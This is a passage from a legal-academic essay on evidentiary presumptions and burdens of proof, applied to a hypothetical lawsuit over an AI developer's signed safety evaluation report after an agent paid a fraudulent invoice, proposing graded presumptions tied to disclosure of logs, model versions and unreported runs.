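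Congress had to choose between the theories when it enacted Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The Supreme Court had sent it a draft based on Morgan's theory, because the drafters thought the bursting bubble gave presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect. The House considered that draft too strong and proposed a compromise, under which the jury would weigh the presumption itself as evidence. The Senate committee objected that this would confuse jurors, and noted that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 troublesome years. The Senate's version, which became law in 1975, requires the opponent to produce evidence but leaves the burden of persuasion on whoever had it originally.

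The rule does not state how much evidence the opponent needs. According to the treatise chapter *Federal Rule 301*, courts ask whether a reasonable jury could find the presumed fact untrue, and most commentators regard the rule as essentially Thayer's. Once the opponent has brought enough evidence to meet that standard, the judge can no longer instruct the jury that it may presume the fact, but may still instruct it that it may infer the fact from the evidence.

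Suppose a federal court in the invoice case had presumed the developer's result of zero to be correct, and the jury is evenly divided about the engineer's story. Under Morgan's theory, the jury must accept the zero. Under Rule 301, it can remain undecided and choose how much weight to give the report. The firm has to prove carelessness in either case, so the choice of theory matters less than it would if the developer had to prove that it took care.

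State law may complicate the choice of rebuttal standard, because it normally governs American negligence claims. Where it does, Rule 302 provides that state law also determines the effect of a presumption about a claim or defence. The drafters' note limits this to presumptions about an element of the claim, such as carelessness. A federal court might therefore apply a state's rule to a presumption that the developer took care, but Rule 301 to a presumption that it ran 1,000 tests.

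California uses both theories. Under section 604 of the California Evidence Code, some presumptions disappear when the opponent introduces contrary evidence, though the court may still draw an inference. Under section 606 (1965), others require the opponent to disprove the presumed fact. Section 605 reserves this stronger effect for presumptions that serve a public policy beyond deciding the case, such as the stability of titles to property. The California Evidence Code (2009) gives this effect to the presumption that official duty was regularly performed. It also presumes that the legal owner of property owns the full benefit of it, and requires clear and convincing proof to rebut that.

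Broun thinks California's distinction is hard to apply. He would ask whether the reasons for a particular presumption outweigh the reasons for the original burden of proof. He cites a list of 19 civil presumptions in North Carolina, of which three clearly followed Thayer's theory, eight moved the burden of persuasion and four only permitted an inference. Broun concludes that no single rule can suit every presumption. His argument also applies within one evaluation report, because the reasons for presuming that a signature is genuine are very different from the reasons for presuming that a grader counted correctly.

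### When presuming costs less than proving

Hay's *Allocating the Burden of Proof* judges a rule by two kinds of cost. Process costs are what the parties spend on evidence and negotiation, and error costs are the harm that wrong outcomes do. Posner also proposed a model that minimises costs in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*. A much simpler version gives a test for a presumption about the report.

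Let K be the cost of proving that the tests ran as described, including the engineers' time and an expert. Let L be the loss from an error that nobody detects, and p the chance that the report is wrong on this point. Assume that proof would always expose the error. If the court demands proof, it costs K every time. If the court presumes the point instead, it saves K but loses L whenever the report is wrong, or pL on average. Presuming is cheaper when:

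pL < K, which is the same as p < K/L

Suppose proof costs £40,000 and an undetected error costs £400,000 (both figures are invented). The ratio of the two, K/L, is 10%, so the court should presume the point if the chance of error is below 10% and ask for proof if it is above.

The limit falls if many people rely on the same report. Suppose 100 customers each have a claim for £400,000, and the developer needs to prove the tests only once for all of them. An undetected error would cost £40 million, while proof still costs £40,000, so the limit falls to 0.1%. A presumption may therefore be justified in a single lawsuit but not in a group action over the same report.

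Nobody seems to have measured how often evaluation reports misdescribe their tests. OpenAI's misconfigured health tests and Anthropic's mislabelled runs came to light, but they don't indicate how many other errors remain. A careful developer might persuade a judge that its chance of error is below 10%, but it would struggle to show that the chance is below 0.1%.

Authorship is a much easier case. To fake a valid digital signature, someone normally needs the private key, and few people have a motive to forge a safety report. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. The survey did not measure forged reports, but it suggests that such disputes are still uncommon. Proving authorship is also cheap, which lowers the limit. If calling the head of safety as a witness costs £2,000,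 K/L is 0.5%. The chance of forgery is probably well below that, although the court saves only £2,000 by presuming authorship.

### What the calculation leaves out

Proof rarely exposes every error. If it would expose only half of them, requiring proof does half as much good, and the limit doubles from 10% to 20%. The limit also rises if the firm can expose errors despite the presumption. If it could do this three-quarters of the time, the limit would go from 10% to 40%, ignoring the firm's own costs. If the developer holds all the evidence, the firm will rarely succeed and the limit stays close to 10%.

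Under Hay and Spier's formula, which takes account of who holds the evidence, the claimant should have to produce evidence if its cost of proving its version, multiplied by the chance that the version is true, is less than the same figure for the defendant. Suppose a firm is suing a developer, and there is a 10% chance that the developer's tests did not run as described. The developer can prove its version for £40,000, so its figure is 90% of that, or £36,000. Without the developer's logs, the firm might have to spend £380,000 on experts and reconstruction. Its figure is 10% of that, or £38,000, so the developer should have to produce evidence. With the logs, the firm might need only £60,000, which lowers its figure to £6,000, so the firm should have to produce evidence instead.

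The formula assumes that both sides know what the evidence shows and spend money only when it will help them. The firm does not know what the evidence shows. As Hay and Spier acknowledge, a claimant may pay to search through piles of documents that contain nothing useful. A short list of known faults would help the firm decide cheaply whether to read the rest.

The most serious omission is fairness. At a 9% chance of error, the presumption costs the firm £36,000 on average and saves the developer £40,000. The total cost falls by £4,000, but the firm pays for the developer's saving, even though it did not choose the tests and gets none of the money. A wrong judgment also leaves the firm with a £400,000 loss that the developer should have borne. Because the error moves this loss from one party to the other, its cost to society could be more or less than £400,000, depending on how much it weakens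 compensation and the incentive to take care.

The chance of error also depends partly on the rule. *Presumption of Negligence* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2024) analyses how presumptions affect investment in care and in evidence technology, which for a developer would include logging. It suggests considering who is the "best discovery-bearer" when choosing a presumption. Here that seems to be the developer, because it decides before the test what the computers will record. If courts presumed that reports were accurate without asking for logs, developers would have less reason to keep logs, and errors would probably become more common.

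### A graded scheme

These considerations favour a different rule for each of the five questions:

| Question | What the developer must show first | What the court presumes | How the firm rebuts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued the report? | A valid qualified signature or seal | The developer issued it | By proving on the balance of probabilities that it did not |
| Is it unaltered, and since when? | A valid signature or seal and a qualified timestamp | The text has not changed since the stated time | By proving on the balance of probabilities that the text or time is wrong |
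| Did the tests run as described? | A certificate from an independent witness, such as an AI notary | The run took place as the witness recorded | With enough evidence for a reasonable court to find otherwise |
| Did they measure the results correctly? | The witness's own check of a countable result, such as payments in a ledger | That count is correct | With enough evidence for a reasonable court to find otherwise |
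| Do the results show adequate safety or care? | Nothing is enough | Nothing | Not applicable |

The presumptions about origin and integrity can be fairly strong because the firm can check the signature and timestamp itself, so the developer's control of its own records matters less. The presumptions also apply against the developer, so it can't disown an unfavourable signed report with a bare denial.

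Requiring clear evidence or a forgery action to rebut the presumption would be too strict. French law gives a notary's deed such strong protection because a public officer, who risks prison for lying, certifies it. The developer's head of safety holds no such office, and if a colleague borrowed her signing card, most of the evidence would be inside the developer's building. But Thayer's theory would be too weak, because one implausible witness could force the developer to prove the authenticity of a signature that nobody had good reason to doubt.

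The conduct of a test is more open to error, because even an independent witness can write down the wrong setting or miss an earlier run. The firm was also not in the room. If the firm brings real contrary evidence, the presumption should end and the developer should have to support its account in the ordinary way. The witness's certificate would still be evidence. If the developer ran the tests without an independent witness, there would be no presumption about them, though a court could still admit the report under its usual rules.

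An AI grader's marks would get no presumption either. The developer could prove the marks were accurate with an expert and a validation study. If 100 claims depended on the same witnessed test, a judge should also be able to require full proof once, because the acceptable chance of error would be much lower.

A presumption of safety or care would lack what American courts call a rational connection between the base fact and the presumed fact. In *Western & Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson* (1929), the US Supreme Court struck down a Georgia rule that presumed a railroad negligent whenever its trains did damage. Henderson's husband had died in a collision at a level crossing, and the Court reasoned that a collision alone is no evidence of who was careless. The drafters of Rule 301 doubted that a later court would strike down such a rule. But the reasoning applies well to the developer's report,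 because a valid signature is no evidence that the developer was right to leave out a confirmation step.

### Disclosure as the price of a presumption

A developer that wants any of these presumptions should first give the firm four things:

- **Logs:** the transcripts, the grader's instructions and its marks.
- **Model version:** a hash of the tested model, its instructions, permissions and safeguards, and the same details for the system that paid the invoice.
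- **Known faults:** recorded problems with the agent, the grader and the test software.
- **Unreported runs:** how many there were, what they found and why the developer left them out.

The developer should hand over the transcripts and other records behind the report when it gives notice that it will rely on the report. A judge can limit who reads any trade secrets in them. If something is missing by accident, the developer should lose only the presumption that the missing material bears on, since a corrupted transcript is no reason to doubt who signed the report. If the developer deliberately hid something, it should lose every presumption. A developer that routinely deletes its transcripts before any dispute should still lose the presumption about how the evaluation was conducted, because otherwise developers would have an incentive to delete them.

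These conditions should apply only when the developer relies on the report. Otherwise the developer could escape an unfavourable report by refusing to hand over its files. EU law would also limit the scheme, because a qualified seal already creates a presumption of origin and integrity without any disclosure. A member state could attach the conditions to the presumption about conduct, but not to the presumption that EU law gives the seal.

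### The case for a stricter scheme

A critic could accept the presumptions about origin and integrity but reject the one about conduct. The developer chose the tasks, built the grader and can afford to send an engineer to court. Spending £40,000 to support a central piece of evidence in a £400,000 dispute is not outrageous. The firm may also be unable to use the material it receives. Reading 1,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take an expert more than 160 hours. A formal duty to disclose can also fall short in practice. The Post Office, for example, resisted handing over Horizon's error log to 555 claimants.

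The critic could add that nobody has shown the error rate to be low enough. A popular agent may have thousands of customers, so a claim that looks isolated may be the first of a hundred. On this view, a court should wait for several years of data on witnessed tests before presuming anything about them.

This is a persuasive argument against presuming that developers' own tests ran as described, and the graded scheme makes no such presumption. The argument is weaker against presuming it of independently witnessed tests, because the firm can end that presumption without proving that the witness was wrong. The two schemes would give nearly the same results for now, since no public AI notary exists. The graded scheme would mainly give developers a reason to support one.

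### The case for a more generous scheme

The developer's best argument concerns small claims. If a customer loses £4,000 and proof costs £40,000, K/L is 10. No probability can exceed 1, so by the simple test the court should always presume the result. Demanding full proof would also give weak claims a settlement value. Hay points out that a claimant may sue on a claim she knows to be bad if she hopes the defendant will settle, and a developer might well pay £4,000 to avoid spending £40,000.

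Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation as a way to influence behaviour outside court. He finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden of proof on the other party maximises the incentive effect. The invoice dispute concerns the developer's conduct, so the result would favour putting the burden on the firm. A developer could also cite it to support a strong presumption that its findings are correct, and perhaps even that it took care.

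The incentive argument is hard to rely on when the firm can't get the evidence, because a developer has little to fear from a claimant who carries the burden but has never seen the logs. The point about small claims is stronger, but 100 claims of £4,000 on the same report bring the limit back to 10%. Courts can also reduce K instead of presuming more. For example, a judge in a small claim could accept the engineer's sworn statement and call her only if the firm identified a specific problem.

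### The invoice case under four challenges

Suppose the developer has met all the conditions. An independent notary watched the 1,000 tasks and checked the simulated bank's ledger, and the head of safety signed and timestamped the report two months before release.

Suppose the firm discovers that the head of safety was on a ten-hour flight without internet access when someone signed the report in her name. This would probably prove, on the balance of probabilities, that she did not sign it, and the firm would not need to bring a special forgery action. If the firm's only evidence were a colleague's vague memory that she was away that week, it would probably fail to meet that standard, although the memory might raise a real doubt.

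Even the flight record may not rule out that the developer issued the report. An authorised colleague could have used her card, and the report might also carry the company's own seal. The timestamp would still show that the text existed before the loss. The firm would have good reason to question how the developer handles its signing cards, but that would not affect the notary's certificate.

The firm might instead claim that someone fabricated the whole document with AI. Furman's committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such claims but thinks there have been too few cases to justify adopting it yet. Furman explains that an opponent would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the document would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic, even if it was self-authenticating. This would be easier for the firm than the graded scheme,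 because the firm could meet the first requirement without proving fabrication. Bellin, whose abstract Legal Theory Blog reproduces, thinks existing American rules let courts deter and detect forgeries, including those made with AI.

The developer hands over 960 transcripts and says a storage fault destroyed the other 40. If the loss was random, it hardly matters, because the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.31% for 960 clean tasks, compared with 0.30% for 1,000. But if all 40 transcripts involved suppliers who had just changed their bank details, the firm has lost the evidence it needs.

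The developer has not met the disclosure condition for those 40 tasks, so it loses the presumption about them and has to prove what happened, even though the gap alone does not show that a payment went astray. The notary may have kept copies, which would settle the matter. If the developer could restore the files from a backup and chose not to, the judge could reasonably infer that the files would hurt its case. Hay and Spier describe a similar inference, which a court draws from a defendant's failure to produce reliable evidence that would have cleared him.

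The hashes show that the developer updated the agent twice between the test and the £400,000 payment, so the version that paid the invoice was not the version tested. Nothing in the report is false, so the firm has nothing to rebut. The court can still presume that the report is genuine and that the run took place as the notary recorded, but those presumptions cover only the tested version.

The developer must therefore prove, without help from any presumption, that the versions behave alike in the ways that matter. An engineer might explain that both updates changed only the screen colours. If one of them changed how the agent reads email, the developer would need new tests, preferably on tasks it had never seen. The firm might have caused some of the differences itself, for instance by letting the agent add suppliers. The developer could then use the disclosed settings to argue that the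 firm created the risk.

The firm's expert might try to replicate the report's result by running the same 1,000 tasks on the tested version, and find 12 payments to unverified accounts where the report recorded none. An AI agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so the first thing to check is whether chance could explain the difference. If the two runs had the same failure rate and each failure was independent, each of the 12 would be equally likely to fall in either run. The chance that all 12 would fall in the expert's run is 1 in 2^12, or about one in 4,000. With only two failures, the chance would be one in four, which is very weak evidence of a real difference. The 12 failures would also count for much less if they all came from variations on one invoice.

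The judge first needs to know whether the expert used the same instructions, safeguards and list of verified accounts. If she tested the public version through a web browser, her result is weak evidence of whether the original test ran as described. If everything matched, 12 scattered failures would allow a reasonable court to find that something was wrong with the original run or its count. Both presumptions would then vanish, and the developer would have to explain the difference, perhaps by calling the notary and an engineer.

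The developer might prove that the original run was accurate, for example by showing that a supplier's software had since changed. The firm could still use the 12 failures as evidence that the agent was unsafe, but it would have to connect them to the £400,000 payment. Its case would be strong if one of the 12 invoices used the same trick as the fraudster's. The expert needs access to the tested version to run this test. A developer that refused access should lose the presumption about conduct, because the firm would have no practical way to find evidence to rebut it.
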